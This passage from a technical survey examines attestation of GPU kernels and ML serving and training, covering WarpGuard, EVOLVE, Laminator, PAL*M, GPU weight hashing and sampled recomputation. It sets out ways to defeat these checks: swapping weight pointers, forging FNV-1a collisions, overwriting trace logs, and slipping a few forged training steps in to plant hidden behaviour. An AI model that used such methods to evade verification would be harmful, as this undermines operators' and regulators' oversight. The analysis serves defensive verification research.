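3. The GPU records with that launch's counter must follow the graph of the kernel with the reported hash.

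Suppose an attacker makes the robot launch its navigation model where it should launch the obstacle detector. With shortened, made-up hashes, the verifier would compare these entries:

```
Policy for call site 4a10:  kernel 7c1e (obstacle detector),  128 × 256 threads

Launch record 57:           kernel 91d0 (navigation model),   128 × 256 threads
                            CPU thread 3, call site 4a10
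```

The CPU path is normal. Kernel 91d0 is approved and follows its own graph, so the GPU path passes as well. Only the second check fails, because the policy for call site 4a10 doesn't list kernel 91d0.

The check is weaker if the robot may legitimately launch either model from the same call site. The policy then has to list both, and the verifier can't tell which one the robot should have launched, much as with the electronic lock's unrequested `unlock`.

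The launch record also leaves out the kernel's arguments, which typically include the addresses of its input and the model's weights. Two neural networks with the same structure can use identical kernels and differ only in their weights. If an attacker replaced the address of one network's weights with the address of the other's, all three checks would still pass. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude data-only attacks inside the GPU, and on the CPU they cover only those that change the kernel or the launch configuration. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that corrupted data can also change which threads count towards a group decision while every jump stays legal.

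### Does the hash cover the whole kernel?

The defence against modified kernels depends on the kernel hash. Lindenmeier and colleagues say that this hash covers all instruction bytes, so it would reveal a change that leaves the control flow intact. But they also say that the implementation computes a 64-bit FNV-1a hash over the offset and opcode of each instruction. The two descriptions conflict if "opcode" has its usual meaning, which excludes operands.

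An instruction on recent NVIDIA GPUs is 128 bits long. According to Ivanov and colleagues, it contains the opcode, which specifies the operation, along with operands and scheduling information. NVBit's ordinary function for reading an opcode returns only a name such as "MOV", as eunomia-dev's *NVBit Tutorial* shows. A hash over names and offsets would not change if an attacker edited a register or a constant. For example, if the compiler had stored the 1 that `sum1` adds in the test kernel inside the instruction, an attacker could change it to 10 without changing the hash or the execution path.

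The choice of hash function is a separate weakness. FNV-1a processes one byte *b* at a time:

*h* = ((*h* ⊕ *b*) × *p*) mod 2^64

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and *p* is a fixed public prime. Because *p* is odd, anyone can reverse each step and work backwards from a desired hash. Noll, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*, advise against using it where finding a second input with the same hash must be infeasible. An attacker who modifies a kernel wants exactly such an input. The security argument in the WarpGuard paper assumes that there are no collisions, which is reasonable for accidental changes but not for deliberate ones.

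Both problems look easy to fix. Version 1.8 of NVBit added a function that returns an instruction's full binary encoding, according to NVlabs release notes, so the prover could compute a SHA-256 hash over every byte. The prover already computes each kernel's hash only once and stores it, so a slower hash function would add little time to a long run. However, reusing the stored hash means the prover would not detect changes to a kernel's code after its first launch.

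### Slowdowns and log sizes on a Jetson board

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, with 8 GB of memory shared by its CPU and GPU. They ran eight neural networks in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, and programs from SPECaccel, a benchmark suite designed for servers. WarpGuard can record every basic block or only the start of each function.

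| Workload | Slowdown, every basic block | Slowdown, function starts only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel programs | 2.4–128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2–113 times (mean 26.7) |
| `ilbdc`, which launches one kernel 1,000 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| `md`, which has three long-running kernels | 9.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Eight TensorRT models | 15.5–120 times | 1.9–6.9 times |

The `md` benchmark produced 2.52 billion records on the suite's small test workload. At 16 bytes per record, the log takes up about 40 GB, five times the board's memory, so the prover has to send the records off while the kernel is still running.

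Among the neural networks, YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, produced 1.2 million records per launch, or about 19 MB. A model that sharpens images produced 3.2 million, or about 51 MB. The other six produced between 1,700 and 42,000 records. With the first two models, the thread that forwards the records could not keep up, and the verifier ran out of processing power.

Under block-level tracing, ResNet-50, an image classifier, handled 20.5 queries per second, which might be enough for a slow robot. YOLOv3-Tiny handled 0.22, or about one query every four and a half seconds, which is far too slow to avoid obstacles.

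ResNet-50 reached 82.1 queries per second with function-level tracing, but the log then omits every jump inside a function. If an attacker redirects execution into the middle of a function, WarpGuard records nothing until the warp next enters a function at its start. Lindenmeier and colleagues assume that most hijacking will show up at function boundaries.

### Where the time goes

Most of the slowdown comes from the instrumentation frameworks. When Lindenmeier and colleagues inserted empty routines, the benchmarks ran almost as slowly as with full recording. NVBit and DynamoRIO each slowed small test programs by up to about five times on their own.

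NVBit also has to disassemble and instrument each kernel before its first launch. For the benchmark with the 128-fold slowdown, this took 63.7 seconds, more than 110 times the original program's runtime of 0.56 seconds. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from this preparation, which would add a negligible share to the runtime of a program that runs the same few kernels for hours.

*Protected-Site Control-Flow Integrity for CUDA SASS Binaries* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an unrelated system, also called WarpGuard, that checks returns and indirect jumps on the GPU and stops the kernel if a check fails. It appeared a month before the paper by Lindenmeier and colleagues, who knew of no control-flow integrity scheme for GPUs. Both systems use NVBit. Under Santos-Grueiro's system, the longer test programs took nine to ten times as long as normal, but once the calls to the checking code were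 in place, each part of the checking added less than 1.3%.

Santos-Grueiro also built versions that write the checks directly into the GPU code. On two short test kernels, these avoided NVBit's overhead, which had multiplied the run time by 99. However, the version that enforces the checks works only on code patterns reviewed in advance for one GPU architecture. It found places to protect in 17 of 59 compiled GPU programs. A recorder built this way would probably be much faster than Lindenmeier's, but nobody has shown one that works on arbitrary kernels.

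### Gaps in the prototype

Only one of the three checks ran automatically. The prototype collects the CPU records and sends them to the verifier, which doesn't examine them because earlier schemes cover that part. The prototype prints the launch records at the end of a run, and a person has to compare them with the policies. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain how the verifier would detect a modified kernel, a substituted kernel or a changed configuration, but they did not stage these attacks. They therefore support their central idea, linking each launch to a call site, only by argument.

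NVBit keeps its log buffers in memory that the attested kernel can access, so an attacker who hijacks the kernel could overwrite the records of the attack before the CPU reads them. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that the attacker would first have to find the buffer in a very large address space, and that the contents of smaller buffers are sent sooner. They concede that this gives only probabilistic protection. Tiny-CFA protects its log by checking every write that could reach it, but this would slow a kernel with thousands of threads even further.

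WarpGuard depends on the operating system and GPU driver being trustworthy, which suits a robot whose owner fears malicious sensor input. WarpGuard would do little for a customer who rents a GPU and distrusts the machine's administrator, since the administrator could replace the software that writes the evidence. NVIDIA also describes NVBit as a research prototype with no guarantee of support.

The scheme does not cover kernels compiled at run time. A program may ship its kernels in NVIDIA's portable intermediate code, which the driver compiles for the particular GPU at launch. A driver update could then change the instructions and the hash even though the program is the same. Frameworks such as PyTorch can also generate new kernels from a user's Python code, so the verifier cannot prepare a graph in advance. An operator could compile every kernel beforehand and forbid new ones, but would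 lose some of the frameworks' flexibility.

It is also unclear how often a GPU path log would reveal anything. Santos-Grueiro classified 125 pieces of compiled GPU code and found that 86 had no return or indirect jump to protect, often because the compiler had merged small functions into their callers. Some of the remaining third-party code kept return addresses where a memory error might reach them, but Santos-Grueiro found no case that an attacker could exploit. For many kernels, the launch record may therefore be more useful than the path log, and it is far smaller.

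### Hardware that would help

Lindenmeier and colleagues ask for three additions to future GPUs. The first is write-or-execute protection for GPU memory, which would prevent the GPU from running injected code. WarpGuard doesn't cover injected code, because that code would contain no recording routines and so leave no records.

The second is a circuit that hashes each path on the GPU and sends only the result. They found that hashing in software took too much time from the kernel's own work. One 32-byte hash for each of the 1,024 warps in the example launch would total 32 KB. But the verifier would again have trouble computing the valid hashes and locating a forbidden jump, as with C-FLAT.

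As an alternative to hashing, they propose a tracing unit like those in CPUs, which would write each visited address directly to protected host memory. This would remove most of the instrumentation overhead and prevent the kernel from accessing the log. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can already record in hardware when each kernel ran, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Profiler Tools Interface (CUPTI) for CUDA Toolkit 12.8 is now available*, but these timestamps don't show which branches the kernel took. A tracing unit would also need a more compact format than WarpGuard's. At one bit per basic block, similar to what Intel Processor Trace uses for a conditional branch, the 40 GB log would shrink to about 315 MB, plus the data needed to record divergence.

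## Attesting machine learning serving and training

Even a perfect log of every jump on a GPU would leave out most of what a customer or regulator wants to know about a machine learning system. They usually worry about deviations like these:

- A provider sells access to one model but answers some requests with other weights, such as those of a smaller model or a version fine-tuned for another purpose.
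- A developer trains on data it promised to leave out, or somebody swaps records on the disk during training.
- A server returns an answer without running the safety filter that should have checked it.
- Another program on the server alters the answer after the model has produced it.

A path log helps with some of these. A smaller model has fewer layers and so launches fewer kernels, and a skipped filter leaves a gap in the log where its code should have run. The log helps little when only the data differs.

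### Two models with the same path

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. Most of the work is multiplying a matrix of weights, *W*, by a list of numbers, *x*:

```
for each row i:
    total = 0
    for each column k:
        total = total + W[i][k] × x[k]
    y[i] = total
```

The size of *W* determines when both loops end, and no branch tests a weight. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, the innermost line runs 16,777,216 times whichever model the weights come from. A GPU divides this work among its threads, but the division also depends on the matrix size. Two models with the same architecture and number format therefore follow nearly the same path when they process the same number of tokens. A verifier could not tell from the log whether the server ran an approved coding assistant or a copy fine-tuned to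 insert security flaws. Because weights are data to the kernel, swapping them is like redirecting the data pointer in the `auth` program, but on a much larger scale.

The argument doesn't cover substitutions that change the kernels. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA L4 GPU with 16-bit weights and with three methods that store weights in 4 bits. The 4-bit methods took between 17.36 and 59.36 milliseconds per token, largely because they use different kernels. A list of kernel launches should therefore reveal when a provider secretly serves a compressed model.

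In some models, the path also depends on the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has a small router network that picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. *TaxBreak* (2026) counted 9,305 kernel launches per output token for one such model, OLMoE, which is 8 to 11 times as many as for comparable dense models. If the software launches separate kernels for each expert, the log may show which experts the router picked. But to check that the approved model would have picked the same ones, the verifier would have to run most of that model on the same input.

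Sampling also makes the path vary. A server usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two honest runs can produce answers of different lengths. Speculative decoding adds more variation because a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. In *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026), each pass of the main model yielded about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, depending on the task, when the draft model proposed two. Substituted weights would probably shift this average, but a change of topic would shift it too.

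Kernel choice can also depend on the shape of the data, which makes honest runs harder to predict without helping to identify the weights. *CoRun* (2026) describes how serving software prepares kernel sequences for certain batch sizes and pads smaller batches to fit, for example from 31 tokens to 32. The kernels launched for one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

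### Blocks, launches, operators and jobs

| Level | What one record covers | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction blocks | A few instructions in one warp | A hijacked kernel | Weights and data |
| Kernel launches | One GPU function and its launch size | A missing layer, another architecture or number format | Weights, data and jumps inside kernels |
| Operators | One step in the framework, such as a matrix multiplication | The same, plus the data used if the software hashes it | Whether the GPU computed the step correctly |
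| Whole jobs | One training run or answered request | The files that went in and came out | What happened in between |

Block-level logs are far too large for this purpose. Lindenmeier and colleagues recorded up to 51 MB per launch for small image models.

Launch records are more manageable. Suppose each takes 40 bytes: 8 for a counter, 8 to identify the kernel and 24 for the grid and block sizes. Chen's 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and took 14.83 milliseconds per token on an H100. At about ten kernels per layer, it would make roughly 19,000 launches per second, or 0.76 MB of log per second per GPU. Ten is probably too low, because the *TaxBreak* counts imply about 850 to 1,160 launches per token for dense models. At the same speed, that would produce 2.3 to 3.1 MB per second per GPU. Across these estimates, ten thousand such GPUs would generate 7.6 to 31 GB per second.

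CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, shrink the log much further. The software records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it with a single launch. This cut the time per token to 11.78 milliseconds in Chen's test. With one record per token, the log would grow by 3.4 KB per second. But each record would identify only the graph, so the verifier would need to know what the graph contains. According to *Foundry* (2026), serving software typically builds its graphs at start-up, after several warm-up passes. A root of trust could hash them at that point, but it would also have to detect later changes.

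Unlike kernel records, operator records stay the same when a driver update replaces the kernels. Existing profilers collect both kinds of record. Sah used PyTorch Profiler for operators and NVIDIA's Nsight Systems for kernels. These are performance tools, so whoever controls the machine could edit their output.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) works at the level of whole jobs, keeping signed records of the datasets, software and models that enter and leave each stage of development. The researchers tried it on fine-tuning two small language models.

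A record at any of these levels would have to include a hash of the weights to distinguish two models with the same architecture. The verifier would also need evidence that the kernels read those weights and not another set elsewhere in memory.

### Python and kernels compiled on demand

Much of the code that controls the GPU is written in Python. The processor runs an interpreter that reads the Python script and carries out its instructions. A processor-level path log therefore consists mostly of jumps inside the interpreter, which handles the script as data. If an attacker changes `if unsafe(text)` to `if False`, the filter never blocks anything, but the interpreter still follows its own control-flow graph. To detect the change, the verifier needs a hash of the script and everything it imports, or an attested interpreter that reports the script's own path.

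Kernels compiled at run time are as hard to check in machine learning as in other GPU programs. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes how Triton, a language for writing kernels in Python, checks at each launch whether it has to compile a new version. Serving software may also time several versions at start-up and keep the fastest, so two identical servers can end up with different machine code and kernel hashes.

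### Which code wrote the answer?

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that provides evidence of which code wrote an output without needing a path log. EVOLVE brings APEX's proof of execution to confidential virtual machines, such as those that Intel's TDX isolates from the host.

In the main example, a server holds several models and a router picks one for each request. A client who asked for the large model wants evidence that the small one didn't answer. Static attestation can't provide this, because the virtual machine's hash covers both models.

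APEX relies on a custom circuit to monitor writes to the output. Server processors have no such circuit, and a confidential virtual machine does not by itself separate a program from a monitor running beside it. EVOLVE creates this separation in software.

1. Before deployment, a modified compiler replaces the program's memory writes with calls to a monitor, except for writes to local variables on the stack. It also adds a check to each indirect call.
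2. The monitor runs in the virtual machine's firmware, the software that starts the program. It knows which memory addresses hold the input, the output, each model and four status flags.
3. When a request arrives, the monitor stores the input, notes which model the client chose, and sets a flag to show that the run has begun.
4. At each monitored write, the monitor checks the destination and the return address of the call, which shows which code is writing. It blocks forbidden writes and clears the flag for memory violations.
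5. At each indirect call, it checks that the destination isn't an unrequested model or an internal part of the monitor. A violation clears another flag.
6. When the model finishes, the monitor sets the last flag and adds the input, output and flags to a report that Intel's attestation system signs. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1.

If the client asked for the large model, the monitor would treat these writes as follows:

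```
Code that writes     Destination      Result
large model          output           allowed
small model          output           blocked, memory flag cleared
large model          status flags     blocked, memory flag cleared
```

The check is harder when both models call the same library for their arithmetic, because a return address inside the library doesn't show which model is running. EVOLVE therefore assigns the library to the requested model at the start of a request and releases it at the end. In between, the monitor treats the library's writes as the model's own. This works because the monitor authorises one model at a time. A server that runs several models at once would need to track the assignment separately for each thread.

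The verifier must trust the processor, Intel's attestation software, the firmware, the monitor and the compiler. The monitor is small and adds 10.9 KB to a firmware image of 221.5 KB. Chantasantitam and colleagues used F*, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify the functions that check whether an access is allowed, but not the rest of the monitor. They also assume that a shadow stack protects return addresses, that code is read-only, and that indirect calls can land only at permitted entry points. They do not consider physical or side-channel attacks.

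The exemption for local variables may leave a gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that writes to these variables can't reach the output because the stack has its own address range. They seem to assume that the program never writes past the end of a local array, but doing so is a common error in C.

A larger limitation is that the listed violations do not include changes to a model's weights or intermediate results. The static hash covers the original weights because the prototype compiles them into the program. But if the weights are in writable memory, an attacker could use a memory error to corrupt them during the run. The requested model's own code would then write the wrong answer, and all four flags would stay at 1.

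The tests used decision trees and simple neural networks, trained on five standard datasets and run on a CPU. The largest neural network took up 8.35 MB and the largest set of trees 29.17 MB. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long as the original for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. The paper describes the overhead on a complete run as negligible, but such a run includes about 2.5 seconds of start-up, while the model itself takes a few milliseconds at most.

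Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so a model that makes a million of them per token would take an extra half second per token. Running on a GPU would avoid many of these CPU writes, but EVOLVE can't monitor writes that the GPU makes. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system kernel, which the prototype lacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest the CPU version of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, as a next step.

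### Linking a model to its data and answers

*Laminator*, by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), attests what went into a machine learning job and what came out. It runs the job in an SGX enclave, which signs statements such as these, where h is a hash:

```
Training:   h(model), h(architecture), h(training data), settings
Accuracy:   h(model), h(test data), accuracy
Answer:     h(model), h(input), h(answer)
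```

The hash of the model links the statements. From all three, a verifier can conclude that an answer came from a model that was trained on a particular dataset and reached a particular accuracy. Somebody still has to vouch for the datasets, since a hash doesn't show whether their contents are suitable. Laminator also deals with the Python problem, because the enclave's identity includes hashes of the scripts and of PyTorch. Duddu and colleagues tested models with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters on a CPU.

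*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with Laminator and EVOLVE, extends the approach to language models. It uses a confidential virtual machine with one H100 GPU, which has its own attestation. The main difficulty was that large datasets don't fit in protected memory. Training reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls, so the host could change a record after the dataset had been hashed.

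PAL\*M instead hashes each record when the program reads it, and multiplies the results:

*MSH* = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*dₙ*, *n*)   (mod *q*)

Here *dᵢ* is record number *i*, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in. The hash doesn't need to record that order, because the attested training code chooses it. If the host supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3, one of the factors changes and the final value no longer matches.

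| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters), data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| 50-prompt chat session, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Single-prompt proof, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Computing dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

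The paper reports lower percentages, such as 66% for the single-prompt proof, because it divides the added time by the new total instead of the original time. Most of the added time for a single prompt goes into hashing 15 GB of weights, which a server could do once at start-up if it could protect the weights afterwards.

A verifier needs these statements to detect that a job used different weights or data, which a path log can miss. The statements depend on the software in the virtual machine behaving as intended throughout the job. If an attacker exploits a bug in PyTorch after start-up, the hijacked software can keep requesting valid signatures. The EVOLVE paper makes this criticism and proposes running EVOLVE underneath systems like PAL\*M. Neither Laminator nor PAL\*M defines a statement for a safety filter, although developers could add one by writing another measuring script.

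### Hashing weights on the GPU

At the speed in PAL\*M's test, hashing a 1 TB model would take about half an hour. It would also leave a gap between the check and the model's use, because the CPU hashes the weights before they move to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU instead.

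They arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The GPU hashes each piece of the model separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

If fine-tuning changes only the third piece, the GPU recomputes h3, the hash of the pair that contains h3, and the root hash. It can reuse h1, h2 and h4.

Spoczynski and Melara put the hashing time at under a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than 1 TB per second, roughly as fast as many GPUs can read their memory. A more serious limitation is that, as they acknowledge, current hardware doesn't attest the result, so an attacker who controls the GPU's software could report the expected root. Their design relies on Intel's TDX Connect, which will extend a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices.

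Even a signed root shows only which weights were in GPU memory at the time of the check. To link those weights to a particular answer, the root of trust could prevent later changes to that memory and include the addresses from which the kernel reads its weights in each launch record. This combination would address the weights-are-data problem, but none of these papers implements it.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

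A verifier can also check a GPU's results without trusting the GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) applies this to differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has an incentive to leave it out.

1. The GPU computes the gradient, the proposed change to the weights, for a batch of data and commits to the result.
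2. A TEE on the CPU decides at random, with probability *p*, whether to check this step. The GPU can't predict the decision.
3. If it checks the step, the TEE recomputes the gradient from the same data and weights and compares the two.
4. The TEE adds the noise and updates its own copy of the model. It then gives the GPU the random seed it needs to make the same update.

If a trainer forges *M* steps badly enough to fail a check, the probability of detection is

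*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

With *p* = 0.1, the TEE has a 99.5% chance of detecting the forgery if 50 steps are forged, but a 41% chance if five are forged and a 10% chance if one is.

Even when the trainer is honest, the CPU and GPU results rarely match exactly, because the two processors add numbers in different orders and round at different points. A fixed tolerance would let a dishonest trainer push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the small differences and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the TEE recomputes that step at higher precision. Ge and colleagues estimate that the tolerance still gives an attacker the equivalent of about five to ten fully forged steps. The limits are specific to the hardware and software, so they must be recalibrated for a different GPU model.

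They fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models, on one GPU with a 64-core TEE. Checking 10% of steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, and checking 15% added 11.7% to 30.2%. Training entirely inside the TEE takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, so checking 10% of steps uses 80% to 92% of the TEE's capacity. The added time rises steeply at 15% because the checks need more capacity than the TEE has, and the GPU has to wait.

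Ge and colleagues accept that a few forged steps may go undetected, because up to 50 of them barely improved accuracy in their tests. This reasoning fits a company that wants a better model, but is less reassuring if the trainer wants to plant a hidden behaviour or expose one person's data. The privacy loss could grow by a factor of hundreds under the paper's worst-case formula.

A verifier could also check a sample of a model's answers by recomputing them. Small rounding differences can change which token the server picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. CoRun uses padding to make inference deterministic, which would make exact comparison easier on matching hardware.

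Purely cryptographic methods would remove the need for trusted hardware, but they are far too slow. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of private training at more than 1,000 times for a model with only 10 million parameters. The PAL\*M paper cites about 15 minutes to verify one training iteration of a small image model. In proof-of-learning, a trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and a verifier reruns some of the steps between them. This takes less computation, but the EVOLVE paper notes that researchers have found ways to subvert it.

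### What a frontier-scale system would need

| Method | What it shows about a run | Scale | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOLVE | Only the requested model's code wrote the output | Tested up to 29 MB on a CPU | Monitoring of GPU writes and simultaneous requests |
| Laminator | Which data and model produced a result | Tested up to 14.7 million parameters on a CPU | GPU support, which PAL\*M adds |
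| PAL\*M | The same, for language models | Tested up to 8 billion parameters on one GPU | Evidence that covers many machines |
| Weight hashing on the GPU | Which weights were in memory at the time of the check | Designed for models over 100 GB | Hardware that signs the hash |
| Sampled recomputation | Frequent forgery would probably have been detected | Tested on GPT-2 and RoBERTa with one GPU | Trusted GPUs to repeat the work |

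The largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs, which exchange gradients at every step. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could prove which part of the dataset it used, since PAL\*M's hashes can be combined into a single hash for the whole dataset. But they leave proofs of distributed training to future work, partly because one corrupted machine could send false gradients to the others. When a run restarts from a saved checkpoint, the verifier also needs evidence that the new segment began with exactly the weights and training state that the previous one saved.

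In sampled recomputation, a CPU couldn't repeat even one step of such a run in a reasonable time. Trusted GPUs could, but checking a tenth of the steps would take a second cluster about a tenth the size of the first. The checkers would also need the training data and a saved copy of the model's state for each step they check.

Ge and colleagues write that only the most recent platforms, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, fully support confidential computing across the CPU and several GPUs. The H100 and H200 must pass encrypted data through intermediate buffers, which slows training, and the A100 has no TEE.

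The provider is also harder to defend against than the outside attacker assumed in most control-flow research, because it may own the machines. PAL\*M and EVOLVE both exclude physical attacks. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including ways to verify which model is running. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.
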